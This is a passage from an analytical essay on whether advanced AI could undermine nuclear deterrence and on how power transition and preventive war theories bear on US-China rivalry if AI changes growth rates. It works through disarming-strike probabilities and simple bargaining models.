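Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official interviewed with him, describe three ways AI might undermine these conditions. It could help a state destroy a rival's whole arsenal in what strategists call a "splendid first strike". It could help disable the command network, which includes the sensors, communications and people needed to order a launch. Or it could improve missile defense enough to stop the retaliation. The condition about leaders concerns human values, so AI would affect it mainly if governments let machines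 make launch decisions.

### How well the theory fits the nuclear age

Nuclear-armed states have very rarely fought each other, and even the critics reviewed in *Just Like Yesterday?* accept that nuclear weapons make major war between such states less likely. But Jervis also expected that, if leaders acted on the theory, crises would be rare, the status quo would be easy to maintain, and the military balance would have little to do with who won disputes.

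Leaders have often acted as if the nuclear balance mattered a great deal. In *The Meaning of the Nuclear Revolution 30 Years Later*, a roundtable introduced by Francis Gavin, Nina Tannenwald lists American efforts to escape vulnerability to nuclear attack. Richard Nixon valued nuclear superiority, Ronald Reagan pursued missile defense, and in 2002 George W. Bush withdrew from the treaty restricting such defenses. India and Pakistan have also had repeated crises, including one in 2019 in which both seemed willing to escalate deliberately.

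Jervis argued that states kept competing because planners applied ideas from before the nuclear age, such as the value of destroying as much of the enemy's force as possible, even though this could not save their own society. The critics reply that leaders had good reasons to compete, because a state can lose its secure second strike when technology changes. If Jervis was right, states may spend heavily on AI systems for a first strike that they could never sensibly launch, whereas the critics' view implies that some of those systems might work. Under either explanation, rivals are unlikely to stop competing just because they have nuclear weapons.

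### Counterforce before AGI

*The New Era of Counterforce* (Lieber and Press, 2017) argued that counterforce, meaning attacks on an enemy's nuclear forces, was becoming more feasible well before anyone had AGI. States had protected their weapons by hardening them, hiding them and building many of them. Accurate missiles undermined hardening, better sensors undermined hiding, and cuts since the Cold War left fewer weapons to destroy.

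*Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, a Belfer Center summary, reports that a warhead launched from an American submarine had about a 9% chance of destroying a hardened missile silo in 1985 and about a 90% chance by 2017. If every shot succeeds or fails independently, an attacker would have needed 49 of these warheads in 1985 to have a 99% chance of destroying one silo, compared with two in 2017.

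Most nuclear powers, however, also put weapons on submarines or trucks, which can move, unlike silos. Lieber and Press concede that finding mobile forces is still a major challenge and that states can still deploy forces that would survive. They expect the strongest countries to manage this and the weaker ones to struggle. This is a problem for the example of North Korea, whose small arsenal is of the kind they consider most at risk. Fearon's claim about North Korea depends on the country being reasonably able to retaliate. AI could therefore end deterrence for a small nuclear power long before it threatened Russia's deterrent.

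### The arithmetic of a disarming strike

If an attacker has the same chance p of destroying each of a defender's 100 launchers, and the outcomes are independent, the chance of destroying all of them is p¹⁰⁰.

| Chance of destroying each launcher | Chance of destroying all 100 | Average number that survive |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.003% | 10 |
| 99% | 37% | 1 |
| 99.9% | 90% | 0.1 |
| 99.99% | 99% | 0.01 |

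An attacker with a 99% chance of destroying each launcher will probably still miss at least one. Winter-Levy says a single submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads, so even one that survives could devastate the attacker.

Even a 90% chance of complete success may be too low to justify a strike. If leaders count the loss from retaliation as fifty times the gain from a successful strike, they need a success rate above 50/51, or about 98%, to come out ahead on average. Against 100 launchers, the attacker would then need about a 99.98% chance of destroying each one. The defender can make this harder by building more launchers. With 300, an attacker that is 99% effective against each has about a 5% chance of destroying them all.

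Some strategists see value in a strike that destroys only part of an enemy's arsenal. Under this approach, called damage limitation, losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. Winter-Levy says it has long been American policy. Against 300 launchers, raising the attacker's effectiveness from 90% to 99% would cut the average number of surviving launchers from 30 to 3. AI could make that difference without coming close to making a disarming strike reliable. Most academics doubt that it would matter much, since even a few warheads would cause a catastrophe. According to the NIDS's *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change*, some go further and argue that even a vulnerable arsenal has a large deterrent effect. How much damage a leader would accept is a political question that can't be settled by improving AI.

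### Why independence matters so much

The table's crucial assumption is that each launcher survives or is destroyed independently of the others. If the attacker still has a 99% chance of destroying each launcher but all 100 share the same fate, the chance of destroying them all rises from 37% to 99%. This is because the attacker has only one chance to fail instead of a hundred. The average number of survivors is one in both cases, but when the launchers share a fate, any failure leaves the whole arsenal intact.

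AI could easily create this kind of dependence. A method that finds one mobile launcher may find every launcher of the same type, and a decoy that fools the method once may fool it everywhere. Suppose the attacker's leaders are 95% sure that their AI's method works. If it does, they have a 99.9% chance of destroying each launcher, and if it doesn't, only 50%. The chance of complete success is about 0.95 × 0.90, or 86%, and there is a 5% chance that around fifty launchers survive. Better missiles cannot raise the chance of complete success above 95%, because they don't reduce the leaders' doubt about the method.

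A failure in the command network is the most important case, because surviving weapons are useless if nobody can fire them. If c is the chance that the attacker prevents every surviving launcher from firing, its chance of escaping retaliation is c + (1 − c)pⁿ, where n is the number of launchers and p is the chance of destroying each one. With 100 launchers and a 90% chance of destroying each, the attacker would almost certainly face retaliation if the network worked. If c were 80%, the attacker would have about an 80% chance of escaping retaliation, although ten launchers would survive on average.

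The Nautilus Institute's *NC3 and Crisis Instability* describes command systems as especially exposed to recent technological change. Fearon replies that an attack would disable communications only temporarily, so the attacker would also have to destroy the surviving weapons or overthrow the government before the network recovered.

States have also made plans for losing contact with their nuclear forces. British submarines carry a letter in which the prime minister may have told the commander to retaliate if Britain has been destroyed. Russia reportedly keeps a Soviet system, Perimeter, meant to ensure retaliation even if its leaders are dead. If these plans had a 50% chance of working after the network failed, they would cut the attacker's chance of escaping retaliation in the example from 80% to 40%.

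Keeping different kinds of nuclear weapons makes it harder for an attacker to destroy them all. If an attacker has a 90% chance of eliminating each of a rival's submarine, land-based missile and bomber forces, and the three outcomes are independent, its chance of eliminating all three is 73%. If one flaw exposed all three, the chance would be 90%. A defender that ran all its forces on shared software would therefore lose part of the benefit of having three kinds.

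### Whether AI could disarm a nuclear power

According to Goldstein and Salib, Leopold Aschenbrenner claims that superintelligence could overcome nuclear deterrence by using sensors to find an enemy's nuclear weapons and billions of tiny autonomous drones to disable them. Goldstein and Salib think he could be right but are not convinced. Nuclear weapons can work with very old technology, and outsiders can't hack them directly because they are not networked. Seawater also blocks or scrambles most signals, which limits how well any sensor network can find submarines.

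Fearon thinks AGI is unlikely to make a disarming strike reliable, partly because no machine can predict a random choice. A state could choose hiding places for its missiles at random, like the defender in the earlier example who tosses a coin to decide which road to guard. But this would not hide the missiles from an attacker that can watch them move.

Fearon also stresses the complexity of a disarming strike, which would combine thousands of uncertain steps involving sensors, missiles and crews. The attacker could never rehearse it against the real target, and simulations would depend on guesses about the enemy's secrets. An AI might report a 99.9% chance of success, but its owners would have little basis for judging whether to believe it. Lalwani asks whether a president who heard that an AI had located every Chinese weapon would trust the claim enough to act on it.

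This argument is strong for the whole operation but weaker for its parts, some of which can be tested. For example, a navy can practice following another country's submarines. Lieber and Press write that at times during the Cold War the United States trailed every Soviet missile submarine at sea. Winter-Levy agrees that it was very good at this for a while, but says it never came close to a splendid first strike, which would also have had to destroy the rest of the arsenal. An AI could also earn some trust on questions people can't check by being right about thousands that they can.

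In *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023), which Fearon draws on, Edward Geist of RAND makes a stronger claim than Fearon does. Geist argues that combining all the sensor data needed for such a strike may be computationally intractable, meaning that the work grows so fast with the size of the problem that no feasible computer could finish it. Winter-Levy is reluctant to go that far. Results of this kind often concern exact answers to the hardest cases, and an attacker might manage with good approximations. But the defender chooses how to hide and can try to create hard cases.

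The defender's countermeasures are often cheap. Lalwani mentions netting over roads and decoy missile launchers, neither of which requires AI as good as the attacker's. The Modern War Institute at West Point suggests that defenders could also use AI for deception, by inserting false images into satellite feeds or directing underwater drones that imitate a missile submarine. The institute therefore expects superintelligence to speed up the old contest between hiders and finders but not to end it.

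Missile defense faces similar problems, since decoys usually cost less than interceptors. Winter-Levy cites a possible American system that might cost $3.5 trillion over twenty years and stop North Korea's missiles, but not an arsenal the size of Russia's. Even a perfect missile shield would not stop other means of delivery, such as Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that Russia is already developing.

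All of these responses take time, so the outcome depends on whether AI improves faster than defenders can adapt. If it does, an arsenal could be vulnerable until its owner fixes the problem. Winter-Levy thinks the most dangerous improvements may be the least visible. A rival would notice if a country filled the ocean with sensors, but might not notice that the country's computers had become much better at interpreting the data it already collected. However, the attacker would also need time to test the system, rewrite its plans and persuade its leaders to gamble on them, and its own bureaucracy might use up much of the period in which the arsenal was vulnerable.

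### Can anyone say what superintelligence could not do?

Fearon complains that debates about AGI resemble Calvinball, the game in the comic strip *Calvin and Hobbes* whose players make up the rules as they go. For example, a country worried that AGI might hack its nuclear command system can disconnect the system from outside networks, but someone then proposes that AGI could brainwash the system's operators. Fearon admits he has no answer to that, but adds that a world with such an AGI would have worse problems than nuclear ones.

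He objects that unlimited powers make it impossible to choose a policy. If AGI could do anything physics permits, the only rational course would be to destroy all work on it everywhere. Racing to build it first would make no sense, because nobody could safely trust even their own government with it. People who assume godlike AI to argue for a race are therefore inconsistent, unless they can explain why their own side would remain under control.

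An obvious objection is that people can't list the abilities of something much more intelligent than they are. An admiral in 1900, asked how an enemy might find his ships at night, would not have thought of radar. Fearon accepts that the limits he proposes are loose, and Winter-Levy acknowledges that AI may invent methods nobody can now anticipate.

This reply justifies uncertainty about whether superintelligence would succeed, but not confidence that it would. If we don't know how a machine might find every submarine, it might still find them all, or the problem might have no solution. Anyone who forecasts dominance still has to say how likely success is and why.

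Fearon weakens his argument by using "AGI" for everything from today's systems to superintelligence. When he writes that he cannot see how a machine could do something, this is decent evidence about AI that works like many capable engineers, since the defender has capable engineers too, but much weaker evidence about AI that far exceeds every engineer. His points about random choices and rehearsal are stronger because they concern information that the attacker doesn't have and can't get through intelligence alone. Deterrence is therefore a fairly secure assumption for forecasts about AGI but much less so for superintelligence, especially if it arrives quickly.

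### Why belief in vulnerability matters

Leaders act on what they believe about their arsenals, and those beliefs may be wrong. Karl Mueller makes this point in the same Perry World House collection, and Jervis made it about the Cold War. If a government wrongly believes that a rival's AI will soon be able to disarm it, it makes the same calculations as it would if the belief were true.

A government that fears a rival's AI could defeat its nuclear deterrent might build more weapons, spread them out, or give junior officers the authority to launch. Goldstein and Salib add that it might set up a "dead hand" that fires automatically unless someone keeps stopping it. These steps would make retaliation more certain but also make accidents more likely. If an automatic system had a 0.5% chance each year of launching by mistake, the chance of at least one mistaken launch over twenty years would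 be about 10%. The government's fear could therefore lead to nuclear war even if no AI could defeat its deterrent. The government might also attack the rival's AI program. One proposal would use the threat of such an attack as a deterrent, which Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, describes as an adaptation of mutual assured destruction.

Fearon considers a planned first strike unlikely and worries more about mutual fear during a crisis. If one side thinks it may lose its weapons, it has a reason to use them early. The other side knows this, so it has a reason to strike first. Each side's fear then confirms the other's, even if neither could disarm its opponent. However, the Modern War Institute notes that a state unsure of what it is seeing may be less willing to strike first, though it may also race to build more weapons.

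A state able to disarm a rival would find it hard to use that ability for coercion. The rival will not give in to a threat it doesn't believe, and proving the threat may require revealing how the method works, which would help the rival defend itself. A state that kept the method secret could use it only by launching the strike. From 1945 to 1949, the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons. It had no need to keep its advantage secret and faced no nuclear retaliation, but it still did not attack the Soviet Union. Winter-Levy attributes this partly to leaders' doubts that the public would tolerate such an attack. The United States also had few bombs for most of those years, so the case is weaker evidence about a state that could destroy every enemy weapon at once.

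## Power transition theory

According to power transition theory, the strongest state rarely needs a war because the existing international rules already suit it. This would explain why the United States did not use its early nuclear monopoly to attack the Soviet Union. A much weaker state may oppose those rules but cannot win a war over them. The danger of war arises when a dissatisfied state grows strong enough to have a fair chance of winning. A power transition is the period in which such a challenger catches up with the dominant state and overtakes it.

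Power transition theory implies that a huge American lead in AI would make a great-power war less likely, and that AI that helped China catch up would make one more likely. The historical support comes from a few cases, and scholars disagree about how to interpret nearly all of them.

### How the theory works

The political scientist A.F.K. Organski proposed the theory in *World Politics* (1958), and he and Jacek Kugler tested it in *The War Ledger* (1980). They describe international politics as a hierarchy, with a dominant state at the top, then the other great powers, then middle powers, then small ones. The dominant state and its allies set the rules for trade, diplomacy and borders, and benefit most from those rules. A great power that became strong only after others had set the rules may feel that it gets less than it deserves.

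A state's power comes from its population, productivity and political capacity, the government's ability to raise resources from society and use them. In the simplest version, power is the product of the three. A large population gives a state potential power, but the state may fail to realize it. China had the world's largest population throughout the 1960s but was still poor and fairly weak.

Organski attributed rapid shifts in power to industrialization. A country grows slowly before it industrializes, fast while it does so, and more slowly afterwards. Because countries start at different times, they overtake one another. He expected sudden shifts to become rare once every large state had industrialized, and suggested that the world would then need a new theory. If AI starts another period of rapid growth, it could bring back the conditions his theory was meant for.

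Balance-of-power theory predicts nearly the opposite. In this theory, two equally strong states are unlikely to fight because neither can expect an easy victory, and the main danger is a state too strong for anyone to stop. Organski replied that equality gives both sides hope of winning.

An invented example shows why he thought parity and dissatisfaction both matter. Suppose a challenger's chance of winning a war equals its share of the two states' combined power. Victory is worth 100 to the challenger, defeat is worth 0, and the existing order is worth 20. War also subtracts 15 whatever the result, so the challenger gains by fighting only if its chance of winning is above 35%. With 40% of the leader's power, its chance is 29%, so it doesn't fight. With 80%, its chance is 44%, so it does. If the existing order were worth 40 to it, it would need a chance above 55% and wouldn't fight even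 at equal power, where its chance is 50%.

The example also shows two weaknesses in the theory. The challenger would gain even more by waiting until it was stronger. And the leader could prevent the war by offering a slightly better deal, since at 80% of the leader's power the challenger would prefer anything above 29 to fighting. Jack Levy, a specialist on the causes of war, makes both criticisms in *Roundtable XII-2* (DiCicco, Chong and colleagues, 2020), a discussion of Steve Chan's book *Thucydides's Trap?*. He says that the theory has no account of bargaining.

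Supporters of power transition theory have never agreed on when the war should come. Organski first wrote that the challenger attacks before it overtakes the leader, while *The War Ledger* concluded that it attacks afterwards. In 2000, a restatement of the theory by Ronald Tammen and others reported that the latest research again pointed to war before the challenger overtakes the leader. Levy adds that the declining leader might attack first, a possibility covered by the theory of preventive war. In *Power Shifts and Problem Shifts*, DiCicco and Levy (1999) judged that research on the theory had made progress overall, but not on when wars happen, who starts them, or how a shift in power leads to one, which are the questions a government would most want a forecast to answer.

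### Gilpin's version

Robert Gilpin developed a related theory of hegemonic war, a war over who leads the international system. In his account, states grow at different rates, but the division of territory, their ranking by prestige and the international rules change much more slowly. A rising state eventually has far more power than its status reflects. It and the leading state then compete for allies until the system splits into two camps, and a crisis or an accident can start a general war. The peace settlement reflects the new distribution of power.

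Gilpin does not predict which side will start the war, and he allows for peaceful change. This makes his theory harder to refute than Organski's, but less useful to a forecaster. It does give analysts more to look for, because rigid alliances and quarrels over rank should appear before the war. Analysts using Organski's theory would mostly watch the size of the two economies.

### The test in *The War Ledger*

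Organski and Kugler divided the years from 1860 to 1975 into periods of roughly twenty years and compared the strongest great powers in pairs within each period. They measured power by total national output and counted a pair as equal if the weaker state had at least 80% of the stronger one's output. They separately recorded whether one state overtook the other during the period.

| Relative power of the pair | Periods without war | Periods with war |
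|---|---|---|
| Unequal | 4 | 0 |
| Equal, neither overtaking | 6 | 0 |
| Equal, one overtaking the other | 5 | 5 |

Every war came during an overtaking, but only half of the overtakings led to war, so Organski and Kugler concluded that an overtaking was necessary but not sufficient for a major war between these states. The middle row fits neither theory well. A supporter of balance-of-power theory could point out that all six equal pairs in it stayed at peace, so the danger seems to come from one state overtaking another rather than from equality itself.

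The pattern is unlikely to be chance. If five wars were distributed at random among the twenty observations, the probability that all five would fall among the ten overtakings would be less than 2%. But the five observations come from only four wars: the Franco-Prussian War of 1870, the Russo-Japanese War of 1904 and the two world wars. With four independent wars, the probability rises to about 4%.

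Levy agrees with Chan that the first two wars should not count, because none of the states that fought them was trying to displace Britain or rewrite the international order. That would leave two wars, and both would coincide with overtakings by chance about a quarter of the time. Even if all the cases are valid, five wars in ten overtakings are compatible with a true rate of war between about 20% and 80%.

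The world wars don't fit the theory very well either. It treats them as German challenges to British leadership, but in 1914 Germany's leaders mainly feared Russia's growing strength, and their naval race with Britain had largely ended by 1912. Levy thinks balance-of-power theory, which focuses on armies and alliances in Europe, is a better starting point for explaining both wars.

### Allison's twelve wars in sixteen cases

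Graham Allison, a political scientist at Harvard, made a simpler version of the argument famous in *Destined for War* (2017). He called it the "Thucydides Trap", after the Greek historian who wrote that the rise of Athens, and the fear this caused in Sparta, made war between them inevitable. Allison and his team searched the past five centuries for cases in which a rising power threatened to displace a ruling one. They found sixteen, of which twelve ended in war.

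The 75% figure depends on which cases the team found, so it shouldn't be read as the chance of war between the United States and China. People remember rivalries that ended in great wars but may overlook peaceful transitions. If the team missed twelve peaceful cases, the true rate of war would be 43%.

The sixteen cases also differ widely. Levy cites William Thompson's objection that Allison mixed struggles for world leadership with struggles for regional leadership. One case is Japan's challenge to the United States before 1941, when Japan's economy was less than a quarter the size of America's. Japan's attack is therefore weak evidence about what happens near parity. The only two cases that began after 1945 are the Cold War and the rise of reunified Germany within Europe, and both were peaceful. Two cases are too few to show that nuclear weapons prevented war, but none of the twelve wars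 began between two nuclear-armed states.

Chan (2021), in *Why Thucydides’ Trap Misinforms Sino-American Relations*, objects to the selection of cases, the measurement of power and, above all, the reliance on a single cause. He accepts that China and the United States might fight, but says the reason might have little to do with either country's growth. He also fears that leaders who expect a clash could treat each other as enemies and so bring it about.

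Yuan-kang Wang, another participant in the roundtable by DiCicco and colleagues, defends Allison on some of these points, noting that he discusses emotions and leaders' choices at length and rejects the idea that war is inevitable. Wang adds that talk of a trap may make leaders more careful. In 2014 China's president, Xi Jinping, said that countries needed to work together to avoid the trap. But Wang considers the trap a way of thinking about the problem, not a theory, because it does not predict when a war will come or who will start it.

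### Whether transitions are common enough to study

While Chan objects to how scholars have used the cases, Lebow and Valentino (2009), in *Lost in transition*, dispute the theory's description of the world. They find that no state has ever been able to arrange the international system to suit itself, against the interests of the other great powers, for long. If so, the hierarchy the theory assumes has hardly ever existed.

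They also find that power transitions are very rare, seldom result from differences in economic growth rates, and are mostly peaceful. Wars more often cause transitions than result from them. The Second World War, for example, ruined Germany and Japan and left the United States with about half of the world's industrial output. When rising and dominant states have fought each other, neither side was mainly trying to defend or change the international order.

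Scholars differ on how rare transitions are, depending on where they look. Chan calls the American overtaking of Britain the one clear case in history. Levy adds Britain's replacement of the Netherlands as the leading naval and commercial power in the seventeenth century, which involved several wars, and France's replacement of Spain as the strongest state in Europe. Even with these, there are too few cases at the top of the system for a reliable estimate.

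J. Patrick Rhamey, who defends the theory in the roundtable by DiCicco and colleagues, accepts that there are few cases. He replies that its central claim is only that parity and a dissatisfied state each make war more likely, and that war is especially likely when both are present. Because this is a claim about probabilities, a few peaceful transitions can't refute it. He also argues that critics concentrate on *The War Ledger* and ignore forty years of later work. Douglas Lemke, for instance, treated regions as small hierarchies with their own dominant states, which gave him many more pairs of states to study. Rhamey says such research has consistently confirmed the link between parity and war.

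The regional studies make it less likely that the pattern in *The War Ledger* was an accident, but they are weaker evidence about the United States and China, because most of the states in them have no nuclear weapons and can't reshape the world's rules by winning a war. Organski and Kugler originally claimed that major war requires one power to overtake another, which Levy considers false because great powers have often fought without an overtaking. The weaker claim that an overtaking makes war more likely is easier to defend, but it supports only a modest adjustment to a forecast.

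### Measuring dissatisfaction before a war

The United States overtook Britain in total output in the late 1870s, and the two did not go to war. Tammen and his co-authors argue that this was because the United States was satisfied with the order Britain had created, which gave it capital, trade and freedom from European quarrels. Levy finds this explanation plausible. He also credits Chan with showing how tense the relationship could be, as in 1861, when an American warship seized two Confederate envoys from a British mail steamer.

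The explanation would be more convincing if someone could have measured American satisfaction at the time. Without such a measure, an analyst can wait for the outcome and then call every peaceful riser satisfied and every warlike one dissatisfied, so no case could prove the theory wrong. Researchers have tried to avoid this problem by comparing a state's alliances with those of the dominant state, or by using the interest rate at which the state borrows. Levy reports that each measure has drawn serious objections and that most tests leave out dissatisfaction, which means those tests cover only half of the theory.

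Scholars disagree about whether China is satisfied with the existing order. Chan thinks that China has mostly accepted it, and that the United States has often been the one trying to change it. In the same roundtable, Ja Ian Chong points to China's economic punishment of South Korea and Australia and its harassment of other countries' boats in the South China Sea. Rhamey argues that China has held back over Taiwan more likely because it can't yet carry out an invasion than because it is content. His point applies equally to the American case, since peace alone doesn't show that a rising state is satisfied.

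Rhamey concedes that a dissatisfied dominant state would be a serious problem for the theory, which assumes that the dominant state is satisfied with the rules it wrote. He suggests measuring satisfaction with several indicators combined, including whether a state has the status it thinks it has earned. Scholars haven't agreed on how to weigh these indicators, so a forecast for 2035 has to rely on a judgment about Chinese intentions that the theory doesn't supply.

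### What follows if AI changes growth rates

*An Exploration of AI and Power Transition Theory* (2026), a preprint posted in August on a site run by the American Political Science Association, argues that writers on AI and world politics have mostly treated AI as a separate capability or a matter for particular industries. It argues that power transition theory suits the subject better because it already traces power to population, productivity and political capacity. AI can affect all three, by doing the work of people, making each worker more productive, or helping a government raise and direct resources. The preprint has not been peer-reviewed, and its argument is conceptual, so it offers a way to organize a forecast but no evidence for one.

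The consequences depend on which country's growth AI raises. Suppose a challenger starts with 65% of the leader's output, which is Ding's figure for China at market exchange rates, and grows by 4% a year while the leader grows by 2%. The table shows how many years each stage takes under different assumptions about AI, with growth treated as continuous.

| Effect of AI | Leader's growth | Challenger's growth | Challenger reaches 80% | Challenger overtakes | Leader falls below 80% |
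|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 4% | 10 years | 22 years | 33 years |
| Adds 3 points to the leader | 5% | 4% | Never | Never | Never |
| Adds 3 points to the challenger | 2% | 7% | 4 years | 9 years | 13 years |
| Adds 3 points to both | 5% | 7% | 10 years | 22 years | 33 years |
| Doubles both growth rates | 4% | 8% | 5 years | 11 years | 16 years |

If AI adds the same number of percentage points to both states' growth rates, the transition happens when it would have without AI. If AI doubles both growth rates, the transition comes in half the time, because the faster-growing state gains more percentage points. To apply the theory, a forecaster who expects AI to help both sides equally therefore has to specify what "equally" means.

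If AI helps only the leading state, the challenger never reaches parity, so power transition theory predicts peace. Balance-of-power theory instead predicts growing alarm among other states. The prediction of peace also doesn't account for the possibility that a challenger that had expected to catch up might see its chance disappearing and decide to fight while it still can.

A faster transition could be more or less dangerous, depending on whether the risk of war builds up with each year near parity or comes from the transition itself. In *The War Ledger*, half of the overtakings led to war in periods of about twenty years, equivalent to a risk of about 3.4% a year. If that yearly risk stayed constant, the pair would have a 54% chance of war over the 22 years they spend near parity without AI, and about a 27% chance over the nine years they spend there if AI helps only the challenger. If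 the risk comes from the transition itself, shortening it would not help, and leaders would have less time to adjust the rules peacefully. Organski and Kugler's data don't show which is true, and a rate taken from ten overtakings, most of them before nuclear weapons, can't support an actual probability.

The choice of measure can even reverse the forecast. China's GDP, adjusted for price differences between countries, passed that of the United States in the 2010s. By this measure, the two countries have already gone through much of the dangerous period without a war, and an AI boom in the United States would bring them back toward parity. If China's economy were 30% larger and America's grew one percentage point a year faster, US output would again reach 80% of China's after four years and would equal it after 26. The theory gives no clear guidance about a dominant state that falls behind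 and then overtakes its challenger.

Political capacity could change faster than output. If a challenger with 65% of the leader's output became able to mobilize a quarter more of it for national purposes, while the leader's capacity stayed the same, its power would rise to 81% of the leader's, which is enough for parity without any extra growth. AI might help a government do this by finding unpaid taxes or directing investment better, but a few powerful AI companies might also be harder to tax than millions of ordinary firms.

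Attempts to slow a challenger affect its satisfaction as well as its growth. American controls on chip exports may delay parity, but they also give China a reason to think the existing order is meant to hold it down. In the earlier invented example, a challenger that received 20 from the existing order needed a 35% chance of winning for war to be worthwhile. If restrictions cut that benefit to 10, it would need only a 25% chance, which it would have with a third of the leader's power. A control that slowed China only slightly could therefore increase the risk of war it was supposed to reduce.

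### What follows if output no longer depends on population

Supporters of the theory have long expected China to challenge the United States, mainly because of its population. With about four times as many people, China needs only a quarter of America's output per person to have an economy of the same size. AI that could replace most workers would remove this advantage.

Suppose that output depends only on the number of equally productive workers, human or machine. The leader has 340 million people, the challenger has 1.4 billion, and the leader always has three times as many machine workers as the challenger. If the leader has 300 million machines and the challenger has 100 million, the challenger's output is still more than twice the leader's. If they have 3 billion and 1 billion, the leader's output is about 40% larger. The leader overtakes the challenger when it has about 1.6 billion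 machines, although neither population has changed. As the number of machines grows further, the ratio of their outputs approaches three to one, and population has little effect on it.

Rhamey expects China's aging population to hold back its growth, but labor-replacing AI could make up for the missing workers. It could therefore help China over the next decade or two and later take away the advantage of its size. Which effect came first would depend on whether China could get enough computing power before machines outnumbered people.

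*AI, Geopolitics, and National Security (Chapter 8)* (2026), another preprint that has not been peer-reviewed, argues that rivalry in AI increasingly depends on control of semiconductors, data centers and industrial coordination, and on how well institutions adopt the technology. A forecaster who accepts this would replace population with chips and electricity in Organski's account of national power. Political capacity would still matter, because a government would have to secure and use those resources.

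Substituting AI for human workers would make long-range forecasts much less reliable. Demographers can estimate fairly well how many working-age adults China will have in 2040, because most of them are already alive. The number of AI workers could double in a year if a country built enough data centers, or fall if it lost access to chips. Two states might overtake each other several times in a decade. Gilpin described a gap between a state's power and its place in the international order. That gap could then open in a few years, while borders, alliances and voting rights in international institutions would still take decades to change.

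## Preventive war and the commitment problem

Power transition theory cannot explain why two states would fight when a deal would leave both better off. James Fearon, who doubts that AGI could disarm a nuclear power, gave the standard answer in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). War destroys lives and money, so there is almost always some way to divide what the two sides want that both would prefer to fighting. A theory of war therefore has to explain why they don't agree on one.

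Fearon gave two main reasons why states go to war instead of making a deal. One is that each state knows things about its own strength and resolve that the other doesn't, and has a reason to exaggerate how strong and resolved it is. The other is the commitment problem, in which both states can see a deal they prefer to war, but at least one would later have a reason to break it and no higher authority could enforce it.

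Preventive war, which a state begins because it expects to be weaker later, is the clearest example of a commitment problem. A rising state might promise not to use its future strength in exchange for being left alone today, but nothing will hold it to that promise once it is strong. The declining state knows this and may prefer to fight while its chances are still good. War can happen even if neither government misjudges anything and the rising state isn't aggressive now.

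In *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), Robert Powell showed that the same mechanism operates when a state can gain by striking first, or when a concession would make the rival stronger. All of these situations involve a large and rapid shift in power. The rising state can compensate its rival a little at a time if power shifts slowly, but in a rapid shift the declining state may lose more than the rising state can offer it today.

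### A model with two periods

Suppose two states are dividing something worth 1 today and F in the future. In each period the rising state proposes a division, and the declining state accepts it or fights. The winner of a war takes everything from then on. The declining state would win with probability p today and q later, and war would reduce its payoff by c in either period.

Fighting today is worth p(1 + F) − c to the declining state. If it keeps the peace, it can get at most the whole of today's stake, which is 1. Later, the rising state will offer it only what it could expect from a war, Fq − c, or nothing if that number is negative. It therefore fights today if

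p(1 + F) − c > 1 + max(0, Fq − c).

The table uses p = 0.6 and F = 4.

| Later chance of winning (q) | Cost of war (c) | Value of fighting now | Most it can get from peace | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.5 | 2.5 | 1.3 | Fights |
| 55% | 0.5 | 2.5 | 2.7 | Settles |
| 20% | 2.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | Settles |

When q is 20% and war causes only small losses, the states fight even though a better deal exists. The two periods are worth 5 in total. If war also reduces the rising state's payoff by 0.5, it can expect 0.4 × 5 − 0.5 = 1.5 from fighting, so both sides would do better than in a war if the declining state got 3 and the rising state got 2. But the declining state can receive only 1 of its 3 today. It would have to trust the rising state to hand over the other 2 later, when handing over 0.3 would be enough to avoid a war.

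When q is 55%, the declining state loses little by waiting, and the rising state can compensate it for that loss out of today's stake. As long as war remains a credible option later (Fq > c), the cost of war cancels out and the condition for war becomes F(p − q) > 1 − p. With these numbers, the declining state fights if its chance of winning will fall by more than ten percentage points. If the future were worth 20 instead of 4, a fall of more than two points would be enough. Forecasts of an AI boom could therefore make smaller shifts dangerous by raising the expected value of the future.

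When war costs 2.5, half of everything at stake, the declining state settles even though it expects to get nothing later. Nuclear deterrence works similarly. If q is 20%, the declining state would fight at any cost below 2.

These results depend on several assumptions:

- Each state acts as a single decision-maker, and both know p, q and c.
- A war settles the dispute permanently.
- The rising state cannot slow its own rise, or give its rival anything today that would protect it later.
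- The rising state makes the offers, so it never gives its rival more than it has to. If the declining state could bargain for more later, it would have less reason to fight now.

### Which state attacks

In Organski's original theory, the dissatisfied challenger attacks. In *The Origins of Major War* (2000), Dale Copeland argued that major wars are usually started by the strongest military power, when its leaders believe their country's decline will be deep and unavoidable. In 1914, for example, Germany had the best army in Europe, but Russia had far more land and people and was due to complete a large military expansion around 1917. Copeland added that when there are several great powers, a declining state must be much stronger than each of the others before it attacks, since it may have to fight more than one. When there are only two, it may attack even if it is no stronger than its rival.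 If the United States and China are today's only great powers, as Lind maintains, the two-power condition applies.

The model supports part of Copeland's argument. If the declining state's chance of winning today is 90% instead of 60%, a fall of more than 2.5 percentage points in that chance is enough for war. The declining state already expects to win nearly everything by fighting, so the rising state can offer it little more.

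Which country would attack over AI therefore depends on which one thinks it is about to decline. China might fear an American breakthrough, while the United States, as the stronger military power, might fear a Chinese one. A country that already had AGI might also see its lead shrinking and attack to stop others from catching up. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND working paper, Burdette and Demelash think a state is more likely to fight to keep a monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from getting one, but they consider either kind of war unlikely.

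### What states did when they expected a shift

The theory has difficulty explaining why the United States did not attack the Soviet Union during the American nuclear monopoly of 1945 to 1949. American leaders knew that the Soviet Union would eventually build a bomb and that a war would then be far worse for the United States. Some officers and officials wanted to attack first, but neither President Truman nor his main advisers agreed.

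One explanation is that the United States was less likely to win than its nuclear monopoly suggests. It had about nine bombs in 1946 and fifty in 1948. In May 1949 a military committee led by General Hubert Harmon concluded that the planned atomic attack on seventy Soviet cities would not by itself make the Soviet Union surrender, and that Soviet troops could still advance quickly into Western Europe. American leaders also thought they had more time than they did. On September 20, 1949, three weeks after the Soviet Union tested its first bomb, the CIA named mid-1953 as the most likely date for a Soviet bomb.

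These facts make the decision consistent with the theory, but someone applying it in 1946 could have chosen numbers that led them to predict war. Many Americans also thought an unprovoked attack would be wrong. An analyst can count this objection as part of the cost of war, but if the cost includes anything that might stop a government from attacking, the theory can explain every peaceful outcome after the fact.

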